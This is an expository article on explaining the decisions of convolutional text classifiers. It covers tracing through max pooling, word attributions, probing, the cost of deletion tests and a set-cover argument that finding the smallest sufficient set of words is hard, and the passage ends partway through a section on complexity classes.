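# The cost of tracing a text classifier's decisions back to its words, and the alternatives of attribution and probing

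## How a text CNN decides, and what it can mean to explain a decision

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, or questions by the kind of answer they call for. A convolutional neural network for text, or text CNN, is a classifier that slides small scoring patterns, called filters, over the words. It keeps the highest score each filter reaches anywhere in the text and computes the class from those scores alone.

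People who rely on a classifier often want to know why it put a particular text in its class, and the answer usually has to trace the decision back to the words. Some explanations of a text CNN's decision take hardly more computation than the decision itself. Others require a search through combinations of words, and the number of combinations doubles with each word added to the text. The amount of computation needed depends mostly on what exactly one wants to know.

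### From words to a class

The architecture dates from 2014, when Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* placed a single layer of filters on top of pretrained word vectors. Other researchers published text CNNs that year, including one with several layers of filters. According to *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Kim's network performed about as well as the deeper one, and much of its appeal was its simplicity.

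Each word has a word vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have vectors close together. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that an earlier program had learned from 100 billion words of Google News, and in some versions let training adjust them further. This adjustment affects which words the network can tell apart. In the original vectors, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. After training on film reviews, it was "terrible".

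A filter scores n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A filter of width three holds one weight for every number in three word vectors, 900 weights in Kim's case. Its score for an n-gram is the sum of all the products of weight and number. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, write the score of n-gram i under filter j as

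F_ij = u_i · f_j

where u_i stands for the n-gram's word vectors laid end to end and f_j for the filter's weights. A text of N words has N − n + 1 n-grams of width n, and the filter scores all of them. Max pooling then keeps one number per filter, the highest:

p_j = ReLU(max_i F_ij)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Kim applied it before taking the maximum instead of after, which gives the same result because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. Kim also added a constant to each filter's scores, but the constant is the same for every n-gram, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

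All the p_j together make up the pooled vector p. It has one entry per filter, however long the text, and nothing else about the text gets any further. The output layer multiplies it by a table of weights W that has one row per class:

class scores = Wp

The highest score decides the class. A last function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so for the purpose of explanation it is easier to stay with the scores and look at the margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of its rival. If a is the predicted class and b the rival, then, leaving constants aside,

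margin = Σ_j (W_aj − W_bj) p_j

The last step is therefore a weighted sum. Every operation between the word vectors and the margin is multiplication or addition, except the maximum and the ReLU.

In 2014 Kim's networks beat the best published results on four of seven tasks, and the best one reached 88.1% accuracy on SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative sentences from film reviews. Text classification has since largely moved to transformers, networks in which the internal representation of each word draws on other words throughout the text. The course text *Natural Language Processing* (2026) presents text CNNs as one of the basic neural models and describes transformers as having "revolutionised" the field. Valdes Gonzalez's *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares current options and does not include a text CNN. In that study, BERT, a transformer from 2018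 that was trained further for the task, got about 94.5% right on SST-2, as did the large language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples in its prompt. The estimated cost per million texts was $8 for BERT and $600 for Claude. The study divided the data differently from Kim, so 88.1% and 94.5% are only loosely comparable, and stronger language models have come out since. Small classifiers can still compete, though. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), a linear model on top of ready-made sentence vectors was more accurate than every language model tested and used far less energy.

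### A six-word review

For example, a network might classify the text "superb acting wonderful music dull ending" using three filters of width one, so that every n-gram is a single word. Filter A gives high scores to words of praise, filter B to words of complaint, and filter C to words about music.

| Filter | superb | acting | wonderful | music | dull | ending | Pooled value | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
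| A | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two classes are positive and negative, and the last column gives each filter's weight for the positive class minus its weight for the negative class. The margin is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, which is above zero, so the CNN classifies the review as positive.

From here on, deleting a word means setting its vector to zero. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) deleted words this way in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, where they tested a text CNN that sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics. A deleted word keeps its place in the text but scores zero under every filter. If "superb" is deleted, for example, "wonderful" becomes filter A's highest-scoring word. The pooled value for A falls from 3 to 2.5, and the margin falls from 1 to 0.5.

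### Four questions behind one word

Papers on text CNNs use "backtracking" and "tracing back" to mean more than one thing. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, use "backtracking pooling operations" to mean looking up the n-gram that supplied each maximum. They then divide each n-gram's score among its words. Winkler and Vogelsang (2017), in *What Does My Classifier Learn?*, trace a decision back layer by layer until every word has a score for every class. Ce and Tie (2020), in *An Analysis Method for Interpretability of CNN Text Classification Model*, call their procedure "backtracking analysis". Elsewhere in computer science, "backtracking" means a search that builds a solution piece by piece and undoes its latest choice at a dead end, which is often much slower. A request to backtrack a decision can therefore mean at least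 four questions, and they have different answers for the six-word review.

The simplest of them is which n-grams fed the decision. Every pooled value came from some n-gram, so we can look up the answer unless there are ties. This lookup is a trace. In the review, "superb" supplied the 3 for filter A, "dull" the 2 for filter B and "music" the 2 for filter C. Jacovi and colleagues note that the n-grams outside this set did not influence the classifier's decision. "Wonderful" is one of these, because its score of 2.5 for filter A was lower than the 3 for "superb".

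It is harder to say how much each word contributed, more because "contributed" needs a definition than because of the computation. An attribution gives each word a score. Going by the output weights, "superb" added 3 to the margin, "dull" subtracted 2, and "music" and "wonderful" made no difference. Yet deleting "superb" lowers the margin by only 0.5, because "wonderful" takes its place. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so asking for "the" contribution of "superb" is ambiguous. With wider filters, we must also choose how to divide an n-gram's score among its words.

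Someone who has to justify or contest a decision may instead want the smallest set of words that fixes it or the smallest set that overturns it. A set of words is sufficient if keeping it preserves the decision under a stated treatment of the other words. It is a flipping set if removing or changing it changes the decision. In the review, "superb" is sufficient by itself when the other five words are deleted, with a margin of 3, and so is "wonderful", with a margin of 2.5, so the smallest sufficient set is not unique. Deleting any single word leaves the decision unchanged, but deleting both "superb" and "wonderful" flips it, with a margin of −2. The smallest flipping set therefore contains a word that the trace omits.

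Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, object to definitions of a sufficient set that remove every feature outside it. Features that support a class might well be enough to produce it when no opposing features remain. Their definition keeps the opposing features, so "superb" must be enough for the decision even with "dull" present. It is, but with a margin of 1 instead of 3. On either definition, finding the smallest sufficient set can require testing a great many combinations.

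Many other inputs would have produced the review's pooled vector, (3, 2, 2). "Dull music superb" gives the same vector, as do all 720 orderings of the review's six words and any longer text whose extra words stay below the existing maxima. Most neural networks map many inputs to one output, and *An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Nancy, Maillet and Barbier, 2022) gives a method for computing the complete set of such inputs in networks with linear or piecewise linear activation functions. The size of this set can vary within a single network. In the network for images of handwritten digits used in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018), some layer values had exactly one possible input and others had infinitely many, depending largely on how many units in the layer were above zero.

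By contrast, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard decoder-only transformers, the type behind most large language models, different prompts almost surely lead to different final states. They also gave an algorithm that recovers the exact text from one layer's hidden states. At each position, it tries candidate words until one reproduces the stored state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery from such models as a problem with a single correct answer, where the difficulty is computing it efficiently. The proof does not cover text CNNs, because it requires every component of the network to be smooth in a strict mathematical sense, and a maximum is not. No other proof could extend the result to them, because max pooling discards the losing scores, and the wording of the review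 can't be computed from (3, 2, 2) without them.

What information a hidden layer holds is a separate question from what determined the decision, as filter C in the example shows. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from a network's hidden values. One trained on the pooled vector would do well at telling whether a review mentions music. But the output weight of filter C is zero, so the mention of music had no effect on the decision. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, also separates the two. It classes the search for important words, and for changes that would break a prediction, as explanations of a single case, and puts probing for linguistic information among the methods that summarise a whole model.

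### The price of one run and the number of runs

A convenient unit for comparing costs is the forward pass, one run of the network on one input. With Kim's settings, which were vectors of 300 numbers and 100 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5, a text of 50 words requires the following number of multiply-adds (one multiplication together with one addition):

| Filter width | N-grams in the text | Weights per filter | Multiply-adds for 100 filters |
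|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 900 | 4.32 million |
| 4 | 47 | 1,200 | 5.64 million |
| 5 | 46 | 1,500 | 6.90 million |

The total is 16.86 million. With two classes, the output layer adds only 600. Kim's sentences were shorter, averaging between 3 and 23 words depending on the dataset. The network that Arras and colleagues trained in 2016 had 800 filters of width two and read up to 400 words, for a total of about 192 million.

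Deleting words and measuring the change in the margin can explain a text CNN's decision without a full forward pass for every deletion, because nearly all the work in those extra passes would be repetition. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze object to the extra passes in LIME, a widely used method that explains one decision by classifying many altered copies of the text, because each copy adds to the running time.

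This is because an n-gram's score is a sum with one term per word. Jacovi and colleagues divide each filter into slots, one for each position in the n-gram, and multiply each word's vector by the slot for its position. In one of their 2018 networks, which classified electronics reviews, a filter gave "still working perfect" a score of 6.42. "Still" contributed 1.58, "working" 1.22 and "perfect" 3.62. Without "perfect", the score is 1.58 + 1.22 = 2.80, which can be computed without any multiplication.

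Storing, or caching, the slot scores on the first run therefore avoids most of the computation in later runs. An ordinary forward pass already computes all 56,200 of them for the 50-word text on its way to the n-gram scores. After that, whichever words one deletes, the new n-gram scores take at most 42,100 additions and the maxima 13,800 comparisons. Only the small output layer still needs multiplication. The total is about 56,500 operations instead of 16.86 million, some 300 times fewer. Deleting one word from the middle of the text takes even fewer, because the word is in only twelve n-grams (three of width 3, four of width 4, five of width 5), and 1,200 subtractions update all the affected scores.

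All this depends on the network having a single layer of filters. With a second layer, the cache saves only the first layer's work, because a word's effect combines with its neighbours' effects and passes through a ReLU before reaching the second layer. The saving is smaller still in a transformer, where words interact at every layer.

Where the cache works, each test takes so little computation that the total depends almost entirely on how many tests a question requires. A trace requires none beyond the original forward pass. Deleting each of the 50 words in turn takes 50 tests, and deleting every possible pair takes 1,225. Trying every subset of the words takes 2^50 tests, or about 1.1 × 10^15, and a 300-fold reduction in computation helps little with that many. Each further word doubles the number of subsets, so adding eight words to the text nearly cancels the reduction.

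## Following a decision back through max pooling

We trace a decision by following the text CNN's computation backward, from the margin to the filters, from each filter to its winning n-gram, and from the n-gram to its words. Every step is exact as long as the network has one layer of filters and only a weighted sum after the pooling.

The margin is a sum with one term per filter, (W_aj − W_bj) p_j. We assign each term to the n-gram that supplied the pooled value p_j. Max pooling has to find the highest score, so a program can store that score's position along with its value. In the six-word review, the filters are one word wide, so each term goes to a single word: +3 to "superb", −2 to "dull" and 0 to "music". The other three words get 0, and the total is the margin of 1.

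Wider filters need one more step, in which we split the n-gram's score into its slot scores, one per word. Suppose "still working perfect", with slot scores of 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62, wins a filter whose output weight is 0.5 higher for the predicted class than for the rival. Then "still" adds 0.79 to the margin, "working" 0.61 and "perfect" 1.81. A word may belong to the winning n-grams of several filters, and its attribution is the sum of all its terms:

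r(w) = Σ_j (W_aj − W_bj) s_j(w)

Here s_j(w) is the slot score of word w in the n-gram that max pooling selected for filter j. It is zero if the word is not in that n-gram, or if the ReLU has set the filter's pooled value to zero.

These attributions add up to the margin except for the constants, which belong to no word. Many networks have one constant per filter and one per class in the output layer. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a filter's constant can be treated as the score of an extra "bias word" in every n-gram. A trace that lists the constants separately is still exact.

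The trace takes very little computation. Kim's 300 filters give 300 winning n-grams with 1,200 slot scores in total, so the trace needs about 1,200 multiplications and as many additions, however long the text. A program that hasn't kept the slot scores must recompute them at 300 multiply-adds each, which adds 360,000 multiply-adds, or about 2% of a forward pass on a 50-word text.

### Backtracking as published

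Cheng and colleagues did this kind of trace in 2019 on a slightly different network, with filters two to six words wide. Each of its 50 pooled values was the highest score among n-grams of all widths. For each pooled value, the method keeps the highest score, sets all others to zero and multiplies by the output weights. It then divides the result among the words of the highest-scoring n-gram in proportion to their slot scores.

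Shares can be negative or exceed 100% when slot scores have opposite signs. In one of the networks that Jacovi and colleagues trained, the slot scores for "overall a bad" were 2.53, 1.40 and −1.16, so the shares are 91%, 51% and −42%. This is harmless if the shares are multiplied by the total, because that returns the slot scores. But Cheng and colleagues leave the filter's constant out of the shares and then multiply by a pooled value that includes it. Suppose two words have slot scores of 3 and −2.9 and the constant is 1. The pooled value is 1.1 and the shares are 30 and −29, so the words get 33 and −31.9. These add up to the pooled value, but each is eleven times the slot score. The method switches to equal shares when the slot scores nearly cancel, but this prevents only the most extreme cases. Using the slot scores directly and listing the constant separately is safer.

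Ties cause another error. The method keeps every n-gram score that equals the maximum, so if the review contained "superb" twice, both copies would get +3 although the pooled value is still 3. Giving +3 to only the first copy, or +1.5 to each, corrects the sum.

Cheng and colleagues supported their method with examples. Their network was over 99% certain that "how long would it take to get from earth to mars" asks for a number, and they traced this to the words "how long". They then found training questions with the same pattern, such as one about the length of the Coney Island boardwalk. Searching the training set this way can also help with errors. For example, the words "what is the" counted slightly towards a number, and the training set contained questions like "what is the acreage of the chappellet vineyard". They did not measure how well the attributions matched the network's behaviour.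 This matters less for an exact split than for an estimate, because the algebra guarantees that the parts add up to the total.

In 2020, *An Analysis Method for Interpretability of CNN Text Classification Model* applied "backtracking analysis" to IMDB film reviews, again with examples as evidence. The method covers tasks in which a text can have several labels, and it displays the results as charts. Jilin University's *Interpretability analysis method based on CNN text classification model* (2021), a patent application by the same two researchers and four others, describes the output as a matrix with an importance value for each token in each dimension. In a network with one layer of filters, we can get such a matrix by tracing one level further down, because each slot score is a sum of products, one for each number in the word vector. This split is also exact, but a single number in a word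 vector rarely has an identifiable meaning.

In *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, Koupaee and Wang (2018) skipped the lookup and read each word's importance directly from its filter scores. They trained a network much like the one in the six-word example, with 100 filters of width one, and it correctly classified 93.2% of film reviews as positive or negative. In the six-word review, their method would give credit to "wonderful" and "music", neither of which added anything to the margin. They anticipated the objection that the output layer might give a high filter score little weight, and showed a sentence in which the output weights agreed with the filter scores. They also found that their method and a gradient-based one ranked the parts of speech in nearly the same order, with adjectives and adverbs first for sentiment. But these rankings are averages over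 a whole test set, so the two methods could still disagree about a particular review.

### Winners by default

Max pooling selects the highest-scoring n-gram for every filter, even when nothing in the text suits that filter, and a plain trace lists all of these n-grams. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a small network with ten filters correctly classified a favourable electronics review. Six of the filters counted towards the negative class. The review contained no complaint, but max pooling still selected an n-gram for each of the six, including "good protection", with a score of 2.11. For one of the positive filters, it selected "my" and two placeholders from the padding around the text. The placeholders supplied 2.35 of that n-gram's score of 2.51.

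Jacovi and colleagues call a winner deliberate if it scored high for its filter and accidental if it won only because everything else scored lower. To separate the two, they set a threshold for each filter. They first assign the filter to the class for which it has the highest output weight. Then they run the network on many texts and record the filter's pooled value for each, along with whether the network predicted the filter's class. The purity of a threshold t is

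purity(t) = (number of texts with p_j ≥ t and the filter's class predicted) / (number of texts with p_j ≥ t)

For instance, a positive filter's pooled values on eight reviews might be 3.0, 2.6, 2.1, 1.7, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the network might classify all the reviews as positive except those with values of 1.7, 0.8 and 0.5.

| Threshold | Reviews at or above it | Of these, classified as positive | Purity |
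|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 |

Jacovi and colleagues take the lowest threshold that reaches a purity of 0.75, which here is 1.2. In a 2018 test on film reviews, they set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. This removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so it was almost unnecessary.

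This makes explanations much shorter, but the remaining terms no longer add up to the original margin, because the original network used the values that the thresholds remove. The shorter list is an exact trace of a modified network, which can be as accurate on average as the original and still disagree with it about a given text. For example, if the remaining terms total −0.5 and ten discarded terms are 0.1 each, the modified margin is −0.5 but the original margin is 0.5. Such disagreements are easy to check for, since computing the modified margin takes only one more weighted sum.

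Purity also measures how often a filter agrees with the decision, not how much it influences the decision. Jacovi and colleagues note that agreement weakens as the number of filters grows, because each filter is then only one of many contributing to the decision. The same setting of 0.75 therefore discards more n-grams in a larger network, and they advise choosing the setting for each network and dataset.

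### What a filter responds to

A correct trace can still be hard to read. In a network for Yelp reviews, Jacovi and colleagues found that the n-gram "go wrong when" scored highly for a positive filter. This happens because Yelp reviewers mostly write "go wrong" in phrases like "can't go wrong", and the filter covers only three words, so it can score "go wrong when" without the "can't".

The same filter gave high scores to "was super intriguing" and "also well worth". Jacovi and colleagues grouped the n-grams above its threshold by their slot scores and found two families. The larger one, with 83% of the n-grams, got most of its score from the last word, usually a word of praise. The other 17% were of the "go wrong" type and got most of their score from the first two words. Summing up a filter by its few highest-scoring n-grams can therefore be misleading, because they may all come from one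 family. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models. It splits a neuron, a single unit of the model, into several components, and a second language model describes each one and then combines the descriptions.

Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, tested whether winning n-grams reveal the real reasons behind a set of decisions. They trained a text CNN to predict which of 28,386 posts about COVID on the Chinese platform Weibo would be censored by Baidu's content filter. Baidu's filter works from a blacklist and returns the phrases it flagged, so the right answers were known. By looking at each CNN filter's highest-scoring phrases and output weight, they recovered five of the most common blacklisted phrases, while a simpler model based on n-gram counts pointed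 to three. The CNN filter with the largest weight responded to "Wuhan Institute of Virology", whose Chinese name begins with the characters for the phrase actually on the blacklist, "Wuhan virus". A reader who knew only the winning phrase could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rule.

Several CNN filters had learned the same phrases, even though training penalised such overlap. A trace would therefore split the credit for one phrase among several filters, which does no harm once the terms are added up by word.

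One can also design the filters to be readable from the start. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) does this for sequences of students' actions instead of words. Training changes only the filters, and a constraint keeps them close to the kind of pattern a human expert would write down. One can then read what the network has learned as a list of actions that must be present or absent.

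### Words the trace leaves out

A trace shows which n-grams the network used, but some of them may not have been needed. If "superb" were deleted from the six-word review, for example, "wonderful" would take its place. A program can show such replacements by also storing each filter's second-highest score. For filters of width one, deleting the winning word lowers the pooled value by the gap between the two scores. With wider filters, deleting a word changes every n-gram that contains it, so the program has to go back to the cached slot scores.

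A word can also influence a decision by lowering its n-gram's score so that max pooling doesn't select it. In the electronics network of Jacovi and colleagues, one filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 9.50 and "is not useful" only 2.86, because "not" had a slot score of −3.40. If another n-gram in a review scores higher than "is not useful", the trace gives "not" no credit for this filter, although the n-gram would have scored 6.26 without that slot score and might have been selected. Jacovi and colleagues look for such cases by comparing high-scoring n-grams with low-scoring ones that differ in a single word, and they suggest marking these cases in the explanation. Of the words a trace can omit, readers would probably miss negations most.

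How a winning n-gram's score is split among its words depends partly on a convention. Suppose we add the same vector to every word vector in the vocabulary and lower the filters' constants to compensate. The class scores for every text stay the same, and so do the terms for whole filters. But the slot scores of "still working perfect" could change from 1.58, 1.22 and 3.62 to 2.58, 2.22 and 4.62, with a constant of −3 to make up the difference. A slot score thus measures a word against the zero vector, so it is meaningful only to the extent that the zero vector represents "no word".

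The exact split also fails where the network does more than add. Suppose a hidden layer after the pooling contains a unit that computes ReLU(p_A + p_C − 4). With pooled values of 3 and 2, its output is 1. If either pooled value were zero, the output would be 0, so we could credit each with the whole 1. We could also divide the 1 in proportion, into 0.6 and 0.4, or assign 3 and 2 to the filters and −4 to the constant. The network's arithmetic doesn't determine which rule is right, so relevance propagation, a family of methods for networks with several layers, has to adopt one. A second layer of filters before the pooling causes the same difficulty. We can still look up the winning stretch of text, but its score no longer divides into one term per word.

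Tracing has a further limit in many newer classifiers, because their word vectors already contain information about the surrounding text. Ayers and colleagues took their vectors from a small version of BERT, and they warn that a phrase's vectors reflect more than the words in the phrase. A trace through their CNN ends at a phrase, even though a word elsewhere in the post may have raised that phrase's score. They also pass each score through an S-shaped function before pooling, which doesn't change which n-gram scores highest but means the score can't be split exactly into slot scores.

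Part of the trace still works in classifiers based on large language models. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) re-expresses the model's hidden state as features that each stand for a concept. For a given sentence, the method first looks up which features are active, much as one would look up the filters that matter in a text CNN. It then has to use integrated gradients to estimate which words activated a feature, which takes more computation than a lookup.

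### The n-gram that would excite a filter most

We can also ask which of all possible n-grams would score highest for a filter, not just which one scored highest in a given text. A vocabulary of V words and a filter of width l give V^l candidates. The smaller of two vocabularies used in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) had 18,160 words, which makes about 6 trillion three-word n-grams.

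The best n-gram can be found without trying every combination, because an n-gram's score is the sum of its slot scores and the word in one slot does not affect the scores of the others. Choosing the highest-scoring word for each slot therefore guarantees the maximum, and requires computing only l·V slot scores, or 54,480 in this case.

Combining the highest-scoring word for each slot rarely produces an n-gram anyone would write. For the filter that gave "still working perfect" 6.42, the best words for the three slots are "saves", "delight" and "invaluable", which together score 9.00. Across all filters in their 2018 electronics network, Jacovi and colleagues found that the best n-gram in the reviews scored about 30% less than the best possible one. Some of the top words may not reflect anything the filter learned. "Crt", an old type of screen, had the second-highest score for the first slot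 of the same filter. Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word that rarely appears in a slot alongside other high-scoring words has a nearly random score, because max pooling seldom selects its n-grams and so training does little to correct it. They add that someone could insert unnatural, high-scoring n-grams into a text to push filters beyond their usual range and cause a wrong classification, but they did not try this.

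The highest-scoring n-grams in a corpus are therefore more useful for explaining what a filter does on real texts than the highest-scoring n-grams possible. Finding the top n-grams in a corpus means scoring all of them, but one pass through the corpus does this for every filter.

Maximising slot by slot works only when the score is a sum over words. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates part of a neuron's input in the first layer of a language model as a sum with one term per token. To do this, it fixes the current word as "the" and estimates some quantities from a sample text. It then ranks the whole vocabulary by these terms, and the tokens at the top and bottom tend to share a recognisable theme.

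Yuan and colleagues instead looked for words that express what a hidden layer has detected at one place in a sentence. Their networks had three or four layers of filters. They selected the three places in the first layer with the largest estimated effect on the decision. For each, they adjusted a random input step by step until it produced a pattern of filter scores similar to the one at that place. The resulting vectors did not correspond to actual words, so they averaged the vectors and looked up the nearest words in the vocabulary. For one negative film review, these included "unwatchable", "brainless" and "terribly".

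As a check, Yuan and colleagues fed fifteen of these words, five per place, back into the network. It assigned them to the same class as the original sentence in 93.4% of cases for film reviews, which have two classes, and 84.3% for news articles, which have four. This shows that the words tend to fit the right class, but it is weak evidence that they describe a particular place in the hidden layer, because almost any fifteen words of complaint would pass the test for a negative review.

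Converting vectors back to words is also unreliable in larger models. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, note that replacing an optimised vector with the nearest token can leave a neuron barely active, so they search over actual tokens instead. Their algorithm keeps eight prompts of twelve tokens, and in each of 300 rounds it tries 32 variants of every prompt, using gradients to propose replacement tokens. That makes 76,800 variants per neuron, each requiring a forward pass. The resulting prompts activated neurons more strongly than the best dataset examples did. For a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", the search found the misspelling "exmaple", which is rare enough that finding it in a dataset would mean scanning a great deal of text.

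Unlike the slot-by-slot method, this search is not guaranteed to find the maximum. Sixty runs on the "for example" neuron, with different random starting prompts, reached peak activations from 2.4 to 10.2. The search also needs more computation for every neuron examined, whereas one scan of a dataset can cover thousands of neurons. Without a penalty for improbable text, the prompts turn into gibberish, like "saves delight invaluable" for a text CNN. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared newer methods in *ContextBench* and found that it is still hard to combine strong activation with fluent text.

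## Why finding the smallest sufficient set of words is hard

A trace lists the words that a text CNN used, but someone contesting a decision may want to know which few words were enough to produce it. The whole text is always enough, so a sufficient set is informative only if it is small. Most work on sufficient sets therefore looks for the smallest one.

### What happens to the other words

Whether a set of words is sufficient depends on what we do with the other words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three ways to treat them. Let S be the set of words we keep and z what we put in place of the others.

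| Treatment | S is sufficient if the class stays the same |
|---|---|
| Baseline | for one fixed z, such as a zero vector in every other place |
| Robust | for every z in an allowed range |
| Probabilistic | with probability at least 1 − δ, for a random z from a stated distribution |

Deletion is a baseline treatment. The six-word review has 64 subsets, and the 48 that contain "superb" or "wonderful" are sufficient under deletion. The other 16 give a margin of 0 or −2, and we count a tie (a margin of 0) as losing the decision.

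The robust treatment is stricter. Suppose the other places may hold any word in the vocabulary, where the harshest complaint scores 2.8 for filter B. "Superb" is still sufficient by itself, because the margin can't fall below 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, but "wonderful" isn't, because its margin can fall to −0.3. If the harshest complaint scores 4, putting it in a single open place can overturn the decision, so the only sufficient set is the whole review.

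The probabilistic treatment falls between these. Suppose we keep "superb" and fill the other five places with random words, each with a one in ten chance of being harsh enough to outweigh it. The class then stays the same with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. If the chance is one in a hundred, the class stays the same about 95% of the time. Whether "superb" is sufficient therefore depends on the distribution of the random words and the probability we require.

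A flipping set is a set of words that can flip the decision. Under deletion or the robust treatment, a set is flipping exactly when the words outside it are not sufficient. In the review, only one of the fifteen pairs, "superb" and "wonderful", flips the class when deleted.

### Many candidates do not make a search slow

A text of 20 words has 2^20 subsets, about a million, and testing them all at a millisecond each takes 17 minutes. At the same rate, a 50-word text would take about 36,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster would take about 36 years, but for a 60-word text it would again take about 36,000.

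A search over this many candidates can still be fast if a method can avoid checking most of them. For instance, we can find the n-gram that a filter scores highest without trying every n-gram, because the filter's score is the sum of its slot scores. To show that finding the smallest sufficient set takes a lot of computation, we therefore also have to show that the effects of words don't add up in this way and that no other shortcut works in general.

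The search is easy when the effects of words add up. A linear bag-of-words model ignores word order, gives each word a weight and adds the weights to a constant. Suppose "superb" has a weight of 3, "wonderful" 2.5, "dull" −2 and the other three words 0, and the constant is −3.2. All six words together give a margin of 0.3. "Superb" alone gives −0.2, which is not enough, while "superb" and "wonderful" give 2.3. No other word has a higher weight than "superb", so the smallest sufficient set has two words.

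The same reasoning works for any length. If some set of k words is sufficient, we can replace it with the k words with the largest weights without lowering the margin. So we sort the words by weight, largest first, and add them one at a time until the margin is positive, which takes at most 50 additions for 50 words. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved that sorting also works under the robust treatment for a perceptron, a linear classifier with a cut-off. There, features are sorted by how much the margin would fall if each took its other value.

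In a text CNN, max pooling means that the effects of deleting single words can't simply be added together. Deleting "superb" from the review lowers the margin by 0.5 and deleting "wonderful" doesn't lower it at all, but deleting both lowers it by 3. A list of single-word effects would rank "wonderful" the same as "music".

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) finds the same boundary in neural additive models, networks that compute a separate function of each feature and add the results. For these models, one can find the smallest robust sufficient set with a number of checks proportional to the number of features. If each function may combine even a small fixed number of features, the problem becomes as hard as it is for neural networks in general.

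### A text CNN that encodes a covering problem

Effects that don't add up might still follow some other pattern that a fast algorithm could use. To rule this out for text CNNs, we show that a fast algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient set would also solve set cover, a well-known hard problem. In set cover, we have a collection of sets and want the fewest that together contain every element, as when a city wants the fewest fire stations that serve every district. The result below is not a published theorem, but its proof is short enough to check by hand.

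Let each set be a word and each element a filter of width one. A word scores 1 for a filter if its set contains that element, and 0 otherwise. With m filters, give every filter an output weight of 1 and add a constant of −(m − ½). For example, the text "oak elm ash fir yew" might have these scores for six filters:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
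| elm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ash | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fir | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yew | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Max pooling gives 1 for every filter that at least one remaining word covers, so the margin is the number of covered filters minus 5.5. The full text covers all six filters and has a margin of 0.5. If even one filter is uncovered, the margin is −0.5 or lower. A subset of the words therefore keeps the decision exactly when it covers every filter, so the smallest sufficient set, "oak" and "elm", is also the smallest cover.

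The same construction works for any set-cover problem. We give each word a vector with a 1 for every filter it should cover and a 0 elsewhere, and let filter j read only the j-th number. This network is quick to write down, so a fast method for finding smallest sufficient sets in text CNNs would also solve set cover quickly.

The problem stays hard even if every filter responds to only two words. If each word is a point and each filter is a line joining its two words, the task is to find the fewest points that together touch every line. This is the vertex cover problem, which Barceló and colleagues use in their proof about flipping sets.

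A different construction shows that flipping sets are hard to find for text CNNs too. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. We can represent each user as a word and each friendship as a filter that responds to exactly two words, and whose pooled value drops to 0 only if we delete both. Deleting 300 words switches off at most 44,850 filters, one for each pair, and reaches that number only if all 300 users are friends with each other. If we set the constant so that the class flips when 44,850 filters are off, finding a flipping set of 300 words means finding 300 mutual friends.

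### P, NP and the level above

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the input, N. The class P contains yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of N, such as N² or N³. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The question "Does this text have a sufficient set of at most five words under deletion?" is in NP, because checking a proposed set takes one forward pass.

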